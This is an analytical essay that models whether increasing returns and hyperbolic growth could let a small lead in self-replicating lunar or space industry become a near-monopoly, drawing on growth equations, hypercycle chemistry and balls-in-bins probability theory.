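# Increasing returns and superexponential growth as routes to winner-take-all outcomes in space industry

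## The claim and the terms it depends on

A self-replicating industry is a set of machines and factories that together can make more of themselves from local material and energy. Engineers have studied the idea for space since at least 1980, when a NASA summer study sketched a factory of about 100 tonnes that could build copies of itself. Nobody has built one. The idea is attractive because a modest shipment from Earth could grow into an industry far larger than rockets could deliver. If two countries or companies each start such an industry and one is slightly ahead, its lead might stay small, fade, or widen until it holds nearly everything.

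The argument for a widening lead depends on increasing returns to scale, which means that doubling all inputs more than doubles output, or that a larger producer makes each unit more cheaply. An industry with increasing returns could grow faster as it gets larger, so the leader's size would help widen its lead. If nothing stopped this process, the result would be winner-take-all, with one actor's share of the total approaching 100 percent.

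Most of the writing on this argument is about artificial intelligence and treats space as somewhere an AI-driven economy would have room to grow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of a lead great enough for world domination in *Superintelligence* (2014). Tom Davidson asked whether a country could reach that position through economic growth, without force, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Sytsma (2026) built a formal model of two competing economic blocs in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study. The most direct statement about space is the claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the first nation or company to take resources in space could turn a temporary technological lead into a huge material one without any military action.

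### Equal growth rates keep a lead small

Suppose A and B each land a 100-tonne factory on the Moon, A three weeks before B, and each factory doubles once a year. The yearly doubling is illustrative. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on US industry to derive roughly that figure for a fully automated economy on Earth, and lunar factories could well be slower. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) defines the doubling time as the time a factory takes to double its mass, energy production and output of machines, which need not involve making an exact copy of itself. At one doubling a year, a factory grows about a millionfold in twenty years.

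Growth at a constant percentage rate, so that every doubling takes the same time, is exponential. When B lands, A already has about 104 tonnes to B's 100, a split of 51 to 49. Ten years later both have grown 1,024-fold:

$$\text{A's share at the start} = \frac{51}{51+49} = 51\%$$

$$\text{A's share after ten doublings} = \frac{51 \times 1024}{51 \times 1024 + 49 \times 1024} = 51\%$$

Fast growth alone does not produce a winner, because the growth factor cancels out of A's size ratio (how many times larger it is at a given moment). That ratio is still 1.04 and would be the same after a hundred doublings. A's time lead (how much earlier it reaches a given size) is also still three weeks. A does not have a runaway lead, even though the absolute gap has grown from 4 tonnes to more than 4,000.

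For shares to move, the two growth rates have to differ. The growth condition in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) shows where a difference could come from. Suppose each tonne of plant makes *u* tonnes of suitable new plant a year, the owner puts a share *β* of that back into the industry, and a fraction *δ* of the old plant goes out of service. The growth rate is then

$$g = \beta u - \delta$$

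With *u* = 1, *β* = 0.8 and *δ* = 0.1, the growth rate is 0.7 a year and the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.7, or about one year. If B reinvests only 70 percent of its output while A still reinvests 80 percent, B's growth rate falls to 0.6. The ratio of A to B then grows by about 10 percent a year, and A reaches 99 percent of the total after about 46 years.

A permanent difference in thrift will eventually produce a winner-take-all outcome, even if growth rates don't rise with size. The claim about increasing returns is stronger because it applies to rivals who are equally thrifty and equally well equipped. In the equation, *u* would rise with the size of the industry, and A would grow faster than B only because of its three-week head start. Growth whose percentage rate rises over time is called superexponential. It is usually modeled as hyperbolic growth, in which the rate rises as a power of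 size.

### Five premises

The argument from a small lead to a lasting near-monopoly needs all of the following:

1. A space industry can copy itself.
2. Its growth rate rises with its size.
3. The gain in speed stays with the actor who earned it.
4. Growth can run across enough orders of magnitude for the ratio to become large.
5. The leader can keep the resulting share.

A space industry's ability to copy itself depends mostly on closure, the share of its own parts, by mass or by type, that it can make without imports. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) lays out a plan in which the first machines on the Moon build cruder ones, which then improve over several generations until the industry makes everything it needs. The paper estimates that 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years could become 156 tonnes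 of equipment with 60 humanoid robots, or as much as 40,000 tonnes with faster manufacturing and 41 tonnes from Earth. The smaller figure is a thirteenfold gain, or fewer than four doublings in two decades, which is far slower than the yearly doubling assumed above.

Nearly full closure is far easier than full closure because making computer chips takes heavy, specialised equipment. Yet even a small gap in closure becomes expensive as the industry grows. If a factory network makes 99 percent of its own mass and imports the rest, doubling from a million tonnes requires 10,000 tonnes of cargo from Earth. Metzger and colleagues expected that within a few decades even the tiny chips would cost too much to launch. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* includes the same restriction in another form. The supply of every class of part must keep pace with growth, because surplus steel cannot replace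 missing actuators or electronics. An industry that depends on imports can still grow, but the supply line limits how fast, and whoever controls the supply line can influence the race.

The term "self-replicating industry" covers a network of specialised sites that trade with one another, so no single machine has to build a copy of itself. Metzger and colleagues expected such a network, perhaps with one chip plant serving the whole Moon. They avoid the word "self-replicator" because it suggests a complete set of parts in one place, copying itself in synchronised cycles.

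The least familiar premise is that growth depends on size. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the basic reasoning for an industry that makes both robots and the AI systems that run them. Twice as many factories make twice as many products, and if the doubled population of AIs also improves efficiency at all, output more than doubles. This argument is sound but incomplete. It leaves out the size of the improvement and assumes that nothing else gets scarcer as the industry grows. If a factory has used up the best ore nearby, each doubling could take longer than the last.

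Even strong increasing returns would not change the rivals' shares if they benefited both equally. Spillover is the fraction of one actor's learning and scale that also speeds up its competitors. Suppose B sees every improved design the day A finishes it, and buys parts from A's larger plants at A's own cost. Both industries would accelerate together, and the split would stay at 51 to 49. Superexponential growth increases the leader's share only when each actor benefits more from its own size than from its rival's, which is why trade and copying matter so much to Davidson and to Sytsma.

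The fourth premise concerns headroom, the factor by which an industry can still grow before energy, material or space runs out. Energy gives the simplest measure. The Sun emits 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts, the standard value the International Astronomical Union adopted in *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015). Kennewell and McDonald calculate in *The Solar Constant* that Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of that output (0.000000045 percent). World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026).

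| | Power (watts) | Multiple of present human use | Doublings from present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy supply, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.75 × 10¹⁷ | about 9,000 | 13 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 20 trillion | 44 |

Going to space therefore adds about 31 doublings to the 13 that sunlight on Earth allows. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts Earth's portion of sunlight at two-billionths, which is about four times too high, but the difference does not affect its argument.) Even capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work would multiply human energy use by about two billion.

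Whether this is enough depends on how quickly the ratio between rivals grows. In the earlier example of the thrifty actor, A needed about 46 doublings to reach a 99 percent share when it reinvested 80 percent of its output and B reinvested 70 percent. A first factory running on one megawatt could double about 68 times before it needed the Sun's entire output, so A could reach that share in time. If B reinvested 75 percent instead, A would need about 92 doublings, and the Sun's energy would run out long before B's share fell to 1 percent. A feedback from size to growth rate would also have to produce a winner within about 68 doublings.

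Keeping the share is a different problem because it involves law and force as well as engineering. The leader's growth eventually slows, and a rival that was far behind can keep growing if it still has sunlight and ore to use. The leader must therefore hold the resources it has reached or stay ahead in some other way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this with the Russian state, which expanded its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and still draws power from that land. The comparison supports the idea that territory can outlast the advantage that won it. It gives less support to the earlier premises, because Russia grew by taking land from weaker neighbours, and seizing resources can make one actor dominant without any increasing returns. If every actor instead claimed resources in proportion to its size, the claims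 would only preserve the existing split.

### Ahead, pulling away, dominant, decisive

There are several steps between "A has a lead" and "A wins". A has a lead if it has more than B at some moment, even if the split is only 51 to 49. Sytsma calls an initial, time-limited lead a first-mover advantage. Every race has one, and we can infer nothing from it about what happens next.

A widening ratio means that A is also growing faster, so 51 to 49 becomes, say, 60 to 40. Sytsma calls this divergence. If the ratio stops widening at 3 to 1, A keeps 75 percent and B remains a smaller but substantial rival.

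A share near 100 percent requires much more than that. In a two-actor race, a 99 percent share requires a ratio of 99 to 1, and a 99.9 percent share requires 999 to 1. The RAND study uses a 100-fold income gap as a marker for severe cases, though Sytsma says this threshold is for classifying simulations and is not a definition of dominance.

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that rivals can no longer contest the leader's position. Bostrom's definition is stricter. An actor has a decisive *strategic* advantage when its technology and other assets are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Sytsma defines a decisive *economic* advantage by a process in which economic feedbacks widen the gap until nothing the follower could feasibly do would restore the balance in time to matter. Sytsma's term describes a capacity to dominate, whether or not the leader intends to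 use it.

A party can hold a large share of an industry without having a decisive advantage, or gain a decisive advantage with a smaller share. KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, drew comments on both possibilities. One reader argued that a project would not need most of the world's output, since control of a well-chosen fraction, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Paul Christiano doubted that economic size would protect its owner. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing from everyone else. Similarly, if A owns 99 percent of lunar industry but runs it from a control centre within B's reach, B can challenge its position. A 60 percent share could be decisive if it came with the only working route to orbit.

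The standard also depends on what competitors have. According to the EA Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might count for little today. No fixed tonnage or wattage can therefore define the threshold. Lock-in is a state in which ordinary competition can no longer reverse an early lead, however the lead arose. It does not imply a large share, since two actors with enforceable claims to 51 and 49 percent of the sunlight would be locked in without either having won.

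## How hyperbolic growth turns a small lead into a large one

Under exponential growth, A's 104 tonnes of lunar factory and B's 100 stay at a split of 51 to 49 for as long as the two are equally thrifty and equally well equipped. Hyperbolic growth makes the growth rate depend on size:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = k\,Y^{1+\varepsilon}$$

*Y* is the size of the industry. The constant *k* measures efficiency, including both the quality of the designs and the owner's thrift. The feedback exponent *ε* measures how strongly the growth rate rises with size. The percentage growth rate is *kY^ε*. If *ε* is zero, that rate is the same at every size and growth is exponential. If *ε* is 1, an industry twice as large grows at twice the rate.

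For values in between, the growth rate doubles after 1/*ε* doublings of size. At *ε* = 1/3 that takes three doublings, or eightfold growth. At *ε* = 0.1 it takes ten doublings, so the industry must become about a thousand times larger before it grows twice as fast. These values of *ε* are illustrative, and the values for real factories would have to be measured.

### A straight line that reaches zero

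The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow *Y*^(−*ε*) instead of *Y*. This quantity shrinks as the industry grows, and the chain rule gives its rate of change:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,Y^{-\varepsilon} = -\varepsilon\,Y^{-\varepsilon-1}\,\frac{dY}{dt} = -\varepsilon k$$

The right-hand side contains neither size nor time. So *Y*^(−*ε*) falls in a straight line from its starting value:

$$Y(t)^{-\varepsilon} = Y_0^{-\varepsilon} - \varepsilon k t$$

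A line that falls at a constant speed must reach zero, and *Y*^(−*ε*) can be zero only if *Y* is infinite. The equation therefore reaches infinity at a definite date:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\varepsilon k Y_0^{\varepsilon}} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon g_0}$$

where *g*₀ is the growth rate at the start. Take an industry growing at 69 percent a year, which would double it every year if the rate stayed constant. The date is about 14 years away if *ε* is 0.1, 4.3 years if it is 1/3, and 1.4 years if it is 1. Any positive *ε* produces such a date, because each doubling takes only 2^(−*ε*) times as long as the one before. At *ε* = 1 every doubling takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many of them fit into twice the time of the first.

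The straight line is also a practical test for hyperbolic growth. In *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, Kamimura and Kaneko (2017) simulated two kinds of molecule that help each other replicate on a grid of a million cells. When replication was slow enough for the molecules to spread out, the inverse of their number fell in a straight line, as expected when *ε* = 1.

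### The ratio between equal rivals

Let A start at size *L* and B at the smaller size *F*, with the same *k* and *ε*. Each industry has its own falling line, and both lines have the slope −*εk*, so the gap between them never changes. When A has reached size *S* and is *R* times larger than B, B's size is *S*/*R*, and

$$\left(\frac{S}{R}\right)^{-\varepsilon} - S^{-\varepsilon} = F^{-\varepsilon} - L^{-\varepsilon}$$

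Multiplying through by *S^ε* gives the size ratio:

$$R^{\varepsilon} = 1 + S^{\varepsilon}\left(F^{-\varepsilon} - L^{-\varepsilon}\right)$$

The bracket depends only on the starting sizes, and it is positive if A starts ahead at all, even by a kilogram. Since *S^ε* grows without limit, *R* does too, and it exceeds any given ratio, such as a million to one, once A is large enough.

Forethought's essay on national economies reaches the same conclusion for countries that neither trade nor copy one another's technology. Its chart uses the equation with *ε* = 1, a very strong feedback. The conclusion holds for any positive *ε*, but the growth required varies enormously with *ε*.

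The table gives the ratio once A has grown to a billion (10⁹) or ten trillion (10¹³) times the two rivals' combined starting size. The last column gives A's doubling time after it has grown a billionfold from the 51:49 start, assuming an initial doubling time of one year.

| *ε* | 51:49 start, growth to 10⁹ | 51:49 start, growth to 10¹³ | 2:1 start, growth to 10⁹ | A's doubling time at 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
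| 0 | 1.04:1 | 1.04:1 | 2:1 | 1 year |
| 0.1 | 1.4:1 | 2.3:1 | 106:1 | 43 days |
| 0.2 | 10:1 | 2,200:1 | 170,000:1 | 5 days |
| 1/3 | 5,600:1 | 48 million:1 | 27 million:1 | 7 hours |
| 1 | 80 million:1 | 800 billion:1 | 1.5 billion:1 | 0.02 seconds |

Weak feedback barely increases a small lead in relative terms. With *ε* = 0.1, A's share rises only from 51 to 58 percent by the time A has grown a billionfold. With *ε* = 0.2, it rises to 91 percent, and with *ε* = 1/3, B's share falls almost to zero. We therefore learn little about who wins from knowing that returns increase, unless we also know how strongly.

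The size of the initial lead matters just as much. With the same weak feedback of 0.1, an actor that starts twice as large as its rival ends up 106 times as large. A wide initial gap can therefore lead to near-monopoly even when increasing returns are so weak that they would barely affect a close race.

The formula also gives the number of doublings A needs to reach a 99 percent share. From a 51:49 start, A needs about 72 doublings at *ε* = 0.1, 38 at 0.2, 24 at 1/3 and 11 at 1. Growing from a one-megawatt factory to the Sun's full output takes only about 68 doublings, so at *ε* = 0.1 A would reach only about 98 percent. From a 2:1 start, A would need only 30 doublings at the same *ε* to reach 99 percent.

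B keeps growing in all of these cases. At *ε* = 1/3, B's industry would have grown about 430,000-fold by the time A's curve reaches infinity. B loses only compared with A, which matters if power depends on relative size but much less if B simply wants a large industry.

### Three weeks remain three weeks

A stays three weeks ahead of B for as long as the growth equation holds. Under that equation, how fast an industry grows depends only on its present size, so when B reaches the size A had three weeks earlier, it grows exactly as A did from there. This is true of exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and any other growth that depends only on the industry's own size.

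A three-week lead makes a larger difference in size as growth speeds up, because three weeks covers more of a doubling. When each doubling takes a year, three weeks is about 6 percent of a doubling, which makes A 4 percent larger than B. When A doubles every 43 days, three weeks is about half a doubling, so A is about 1.4 times B's size. This calculation gives the same ratio as the *ε* = 0.1 entry in the table.

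The general relation follows from the ratio formula. If *τ* is the time lead and *g* is A's current growth rate, then

$$R = \left(1 + \varepsilon g \tau\right)^{1/\varepsilon}$$

As *ε* approaches zero, this becomes *e^(gτ)*, the result for exponential growth. For a given *ε*, the ratio depends on A's growth rate multiplied by the length of its lead. For a three-week lead to become a 99 percent share, A's doubling time must fall to about two and a half days if *ε* is 0.1, one and a third days if it is 1/3, and less than four hours if it is 1.

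Stronger feedback requires a faster final speed because A's growth rate changes more over the three weeks. A grows much more slowly at the beginning than at the end, so the period contains fewer doublings than the final speed suggests. But with strong feedback, A reaches that speed after far less growth, which is why strong feedback still comes out ahead in the table.

Growing this fast would be very hard for an industry of mines, smelters and machine shops. A longer lead allows proportionally longer doubling times. An actor six months ahead needs doubling times of about three weeks at *ε* = 0.1 to reach the same 99 percent.

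### Why nothing reaches infinity

No factory network can double in two-hundredths of a second or be infinitely large. The infinity is a sign that the equation is outside the range where it describes an industry, so it isn't a forecast for that date.

In a well-known example from demography, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve in 1960 to world population since the birth of Jesus. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They were evidently joking about the date, though the curve fitted past data well. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

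David Roodman told this story in a 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy, then found that a similar curve fits world economic output since 10,000 BCE and reaches infinity around 2047. He kept the curve without expecting infinite output. A model can be accurate over a wide range and then fail when a factor it omits becomes important. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Roodman quotes, treat such infinities as signs of an approaching change of regime.

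One missing factor is delay. In the equation, every improvement takes effect immediately throughout the industry, and growth happens in infinitely many tiny steps. Roodman describes a simple economy that instead reinvests its output once a generation, in both ordinary inputs and technology. Its output goes from 1 to 4 to 36, and one more round would bring it to 1,764. Growth speeds up at every step, but output remains finite after any finite number of steps.

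Limited resources can also stop hyperbolic growth. When Roodman added a natural resource that the economy used up faster than sunlight replenished it, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse.

Hyperbolic growth can also slow down without a collapse. In a 1997 interview for Web of Stories, the chemist Manfred Eigen described a virus multiplying its genetic material, RNA, inside a bacterium. For the first ten or twelve minutes, the RNA and the enzyme that copies it both increase, and growth is hyperbolic. Then enzyme production stops. Once every enzyme molecule is in use, new RNA appears at a constant rate, so growth becomes linear.

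For A and B, the important thing is how fast growth has become by the time the acceleration ends. Suppose no design can double an industry in less than some minimum time *T*. A's lead then holds at most *τ*/*T* doublings, so

$$R \le 2^{\,\tau/T}$$

This limit applies however strong the feedback is. If the fastest possible doubling time is two weeks, a three-week lead cannot produce a ratio above 2.8 to 1. A six-month lead allows up to 13 doublings, and so a ratio of up to about 8,000 to 1. To reach 99 to 1, the lead must be at least 6.6 times as long as the fastest possible doubling time.

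Forethought considers it plausible that physical infrastructure could double in "mere weeks" at the limit of technology. If so, A's three-week lead would not be enough to win, even with very strong increasing returns, but a lead of several months might be. Who is ahead by a few percent then matters less than how long the leader's head start is compared with the time an industry needs to grow.

### A better design against a larger factory

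Rivals rarely have equally good designs. Let A's efficiency be *k*_A and B's be *k*_B, and keep *ε* the same for both. Each actor's date of infinity is one divided by *ε* times its present growth rate. B, the smaller actor, therefore gets there first if it is growing faster now, which requires

$$\frac{k_B}{k_A} > \left(\frac{L}{F}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

At *ε* = 1/3, an actor half the size of its rival needs a design 2^(1/3), or 1.26, times as good to match it. With anything better than that, the smaller actor wins. At *ε* = 0.1 it needs a design only 7 percent better, while at *ε* = 1 it needs one twice as good.

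Suppose A is twice B's size, *ε* is 1/3, and B's design is 30 percent better. If A starts at a growth rate that would double its size in a year, B catches up after about three years and nine months, when A has grown roughly 420-fold. B's lead then grows without limit. Both benefit from increasing returns throughout, but B benefits slightly more.

Against a 51:49 lead, B needs an advantage of only 0.4 percent at *ε* = 0.1, 1.3 percent at 1/3 and 4 percent at 1. Two independent programmes are unlikely to match each other's efficiency to within one percent. In a close race, a slightly better smelter or a slightly higher rate of reinvestment will probably matter more than who landed first. Hyperbolic growth could still produce a single winner, but a three-week head start is weak evidence of which actor it will be.

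The further A pulls ahead, the better a newcomer's design must be to overtake it. Weak feedback makes a lead slower to build and also easier to overcome. Once A is a thousand times larger than the newcomer, the newcomer needs a design twice as good at *ε* = 0.1, ten times as good at *ε* = 1/3, and a thousand times as good at *ε* = 1.

Exponential growth has no such threshold, since an actor with a lasting advantage in efficiency will overtake the others if growth continues long enough. With increasing returns, an actor with an inferior design can keep its lead permanently because it was large at the right time.

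### The same race among molecules

Researchers on the origin of life analyzed this competition decades before anyone applied it to space industry. Their replicators are molecules such as RNA, which can serve as templates for their own copies. The standard model, due to Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith, is *dx/dt* = *kx^q*, where *q* is 1 + *ε* in the notation used above (Karev and Koonin, 2013, *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*).

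When *q* is less than 1 in the model, all the replicators survive. When *q* is 1, growth is exponential and the fittest replicator wins. When *q* is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic and a replicator that is already abundant has the advantage, which is called "survival of the common". Kamimura and Kaneko call this case "survival of the first" and show that a sufficiently rare newcomer cannot invade even if its *k* is higher.

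The usual mechanism for hyperbolic growth is the hypercycle, which Eigen introduced in 1971 and developed with Peter Schuster. A hypercycle is a ring of self-copying molecules in which each member speeds up the copying of the next, and the last speeds up the first. Because copying requires both a template and a helper, the growth rate rises in proportion to their concentration as they increase together, so *ε* is 1.

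Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz (2016), in *Hypercycle*, call this outcome once-for-ever selection. When several hypercycles are about equally common, the one with the highest growth constant wins. Once it is established, even a much more efficient rival is very unlikely to displace it. The size threshold explains both stages, because efficiency determines the winner only until one hypercycle is so much more common that its abundance outweighs a rival's efficiency. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) likewise reports that a newcomer cannot easily replace an established hypercycle.

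In *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, Eigen suggested that this process could explain why life shares a single genetic code. The code could have begun as a random fluctuation, and others might have existed alongside it. Sharply nonlinear, winner-take-all competition would then have left only one. Eigen said only that a random start could not be excluded.

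Whether one type must win also depends on whether each type helps itself or its rival more. In *Stages of Emerging Life*, Eigen and Schuster (1982) analyzed two molecules that speed up their own and each other's copying. If each helps itself more, only one survives, and the starting amounts determine which. Both survive if each helps the other more. A similar condition applies to rival industries that trade or copy designs.

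Their equations also include ordinary copying, which the simple hyperbolic equation leaves out. At low concentrations, molecules seldom meet a helper, so ordinary copying dominates and the most efficient type prevails. Being numerous becomes an advantage only at high concentrations. An industry could have a similar early period, when its growth rate hardly depends on its size and success depends almost entirely on good design.

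The experimental evidence is much weaker than the theory. Szostak and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody had yet demonstrated a hypercycle experimentally. Eigen regarded the virus described above as proof, but he and Schuster had called it a rather trivial example because its cycle has only one element. The virus does show hyperbolic growth for a few minutes, but it doesn't show one hypercycle excluding another.

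Most of the artificial replicators chemists have built grow more slowly than exponentially, according to Karev and Koonin. A new copy tends to stick to its template and block further copying. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith argued in *From Replicators to Reproducers* (1997) that the first replicators on Earth had the same problem, and that a varied population survived as a result. In the common case of *q* = 1/2, the final shares are proportional to the square of *k*, so a replicator with a 10 percent higher *k* ends up 21 percent more abundant than its competitor but never eliminates it.

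The ratio formula also applies when *ε* is negative, which means an industry's growth rate falls as it gets larger, perhaps because it mines the best ore first. If the rate falls only slightly, with *ε* at −0.1, a 2:1 lead shrinks to 1.08:1 over the same billionfold growth.

Crowding alone can turn increasing returns into diminishing ones. When Kamimura and Kaneko made replication fast in their simulation, the molecules formed a dense cluster, and only those near its edge had room to copy themselves, although the molecules still helped each other exactly as before. Their number then grew as the square of time on a flat grid and as the cube of time in three dimensions, which correspond to an *ε* of −1/2 and −1/3. A lunar industry that could build new plant only around its outer edge would lose its increasing returns for the same reason, however good its machines were.

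*Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) reports that at most one of several distinct hypercycles survives, but that a new one can supersede it by sharing some of its members. A parasite that takes help from the cycle and gives none can also destroy it, if the parasite replicates faster than the member it competes with. Szostak and colleagues, however, say that the cycle's nonlinear growth keeps such parasites in check. In either case, the winner's greater numbers protect it better against a complete rival starting from scratch than against one that uses what the winner has already built.

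The molecular models also overstate how thoroughly one industry would displace another. They usually place the competitors in a reactor that continually washes molecules out to keep the total constant, so the winner can go on replacing the loser without any net growth. No such process removes B's factories on the Moon, so A gains share only while the industries are expanding. A feedback of 0.1 that would eventually eliminate B in a reactor could leave it with 42 percent of lunar industry after a billionfold expansion.

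## When a chance lead becomes irreversible

The growth equation does not include chance. If A lands first, it stays ahead permanently unless B has a better design. Real programmes, however, lose some shipments by chance. Suppose A and B each send ten identical shipments to the Moon, and each shipment has a one in ten chance of failing. About 69 percent of the time, A and B will land different numbers of shipments. The gap will then be at least 10 to 9, which is wider than the 104 to 100 lead that A gained from its three-week head start.

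Luck can therefore easily decide who leads at the beginning. Mathematicians have used a model called the balls-in-bins process with feedback to work out when luck can no longer change the leader.

### One unit at a time

The model represents each actor as a bin and each unit of industry as a ball. Balls arrive one at a time, and a bin that holds *n* balls receives the next one with probability proportional to *f*(*n*) = *n^p*. The exponent *p* is 1 + *ε*, because an industry of size *n* adds new plant at a rate proportional to *n*^(1+*ε*).

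Take *p* = 2, with 60 units for A and 40 for B. A's chance of getting the next unit is

$$\frac{60^2}{60^2+40^2} = \frac{3600}{5200} = 69\%$$

A holds 60 percent of the industry but has a 69 percent chance of winning the next unit, so its share tends to rise. At *p* = 1 its chance would be 60 percent, and at *p* = 1/2 it would be only 55 percent, which would pull its share back towards half. Weak feedback raises the chance only slightly, to 61 percent at *p* = 1.1.

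In *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, Oliveira and Spencer describe three regimes, which depend on whether two sums over all sizes *n* are finite. They credit the result for powers of *n* to Khanin and Khanin, who were modelling neuron growth. The table splits the middle regime in two because the shares behave differently at *p* = 1.

| *p* | Sum of 1/*f* | Sum of 1/*f*² | Shares in the long run | Who leads |
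|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 or less | infinite | infinite | even out | the lead changes hands forever |
| between 1/2 and 1 | infinite | finite | even out | one actor, from some point on |
| 1 | infinite | finite | settle at a random value | one actor, from some point on |
| above 1 | finite | finite | one actor tends to 100% | one actor, which gets all but finitely many units |

In the first regime, no lead is permanent. Bäumler and Iyer (2025) proved in *Permutations in competing growth processes and balls-in-bins* that with several actors in this regime, every possible ranking recurs infinitely often.

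When *p* is between 1/2 and 1, one competitor eventually takes a permanent lead, but this is much weaker than a monopoly. The leader's margin in units keeps growing, roughly in proportion to the total raised to the power *p*. The total grows faster, so both shares approach 50 percent, and A could stay ahead forever with 50.001 percent of the industry.

When *p* = 1, growth is exponential but subject to chance. Early luck has a lasting effect on each side's share, but later growth does not amplify it. If A starts with 51 units and B with 49, A's share drifts for a while and then settles, typically within about five percentage points of 51 percent.

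In the last regime, where *p* is above 1, one actor receives every unit after some point. Feedback only slightly stronger than *p* = 1, such as *f*(*n*) = *n* log *n*, can produce an intermediate outcome in which the winner's share still tends to 100 percent but the loser keeps receiving occasional units forever. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, call this weak monopoly, and they call it strong monopoly when the loser eventually stops receiving units.

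### Two clocks and one finish

The proof of monopoly replaces the shared stream of balls with a separate clock for each bin. A bin with *n* balls waits a random time, averaging 1/*f*(*n*), for its next ball, independently of the other bin. In the 60:40 example, A's clock runs at a rate of 3,600 and B's at 1,600, so A gets the next ball 69 percent of the time. Listing the arrivals in order reproduces the original process exactly.

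The average time a bin needs to go from *n* balls to infinitely many is the sum of all the waits still to come:

$$\sum_{j=n}^{\infty} \frac{1}{j^{\,p}} \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon\, n^{\varepsilon}}$$

This is the date of infinity from the growth equation, with *k* = 1. When the sum is finite, each bin reaches infinity at a random, finite time, and the chance of a tie is zero. If A gets there first, B has only finitely many balls at that time. A's infinitely many remaining balls all arrive before B's next one, so A gets all the rest.

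The sum of 1/*f*² measures how much randomness the waits contain. The difference between two bins' waits at size *n* has mean zero and variance 2/*f*(*n*)². If these variances have a finite sum, the gap between the clocks approaches a fixed value and one bin eventually stays ahead; otherwise the gap keeps crossing zero and the lead keeps changing.

The classical version assumes exponentially distributed waits, like those between radioactive decays, but the time needed to build a smelter is probably more regular. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (Iyer, 2024) shows that the monopoly result does not require exponential waits.

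The clocks also show why "monopoly" is a misleading word on the Moon, since B's clock keeps running after A has reached infinity. Oliveira calls the arrivals B would have had after that moment "ghost events" in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*. If A instead stops growing at a finite size, B's next unit still arrives at its scheduled time. Iyer therefore treats the behaviour before resources run out as the relevant part of the model. When headroom is limited, the theorem gives the direction in which the shares will move, and the ratio formula for the deterministic race gives a better idea of how far.

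### How soon luck stops mattering

A lead of 51 to 49 means very little in a system of 100 units and a great deal in one of 10,000. Mitzenmacher and Spencer, in *A Scaling Result for Explosive Processes*, derived an approximate formula for the chance that an actor with *x* units ends up with the monopoly, when the average holding of the two actors is *a*:

$$P \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-a}{\sqrt{a}}\,\sqrt{4p-2}\right)$$

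Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below the value in brackets. The formula is accurate even for fairly small systems. For a leader with 105 of 200 units at *p* = 2, Mitzenmacher and Spencer calculated a winning chance of 88.96 percent, and the formula gives 89.02 percent. With 110 of 200 units, the chance is over 99 percent.

Applied to a 51:49 lead, the formula gives A these chances of eventually winning:

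| Units in the system | *p* = 1.1 | *p* = 4/3 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 60% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 79% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 98.6% | 99.5% | 99.97% |

Whether a chance lead becomes irreversible depends far more on the number of units than on the strength of the feedback. Strong feedback makes the eventual winner pull ahead sooner, but it only slightly raises the odds that the current leader will be that winner.

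The choice of unit depends on which parts of the industry succeed or fail together. If a 100-tonne factory consists of a hundred machines that succeed or fail separately, the first row is about right. If the whole factory arrives on one lander, it behaves more like a single ball, and the race begins almost as a coin toss. Luck therefore matters most in the first few shipments, when each one is a large share of the industry.

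In a large system, even a small lead in share is very hard to lose. Oliveira proved that when one of two bins starts with 52 percent of a large number of balls, it will almost certainly never fall back to 51 percent. The chance of this ever happening is smaller than *e* to the power −*n^γ*, where *n* is the starting number of balls and *γ* is some positive constant. The same holds for any starting share above one half and any lower share that is still above one half.

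Near-ties, however, can last a very long time. Oliveira found that the probability that the eventual loser still holds, say, 40 percent of *n* balls falls only as *n*^(1−*p*), or *n*^(−*ε*). A billionfold increase in *n* makes such a close race a thousand times less likely at *ε* = 1/3, but only eight times less likely at *ε* = 0.1. The distribution of the loser's final total decays at the same slow rate, so its average is infinite for any *p* between 1 and 2, even though the total itself is always finite. In Oliveira's summary, a clear leader takes a long time to emerge but is then likely to stay.

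A trailing actor can still recover by luck, but its chance of doing so shrinks exponentially with the size of the system. Oliveira and Spencer worked out that such a recovery almost always follows one particular smooth curve back to 50 percent, so it takes a sustained run of luck rather than a single lucky break late in the race.

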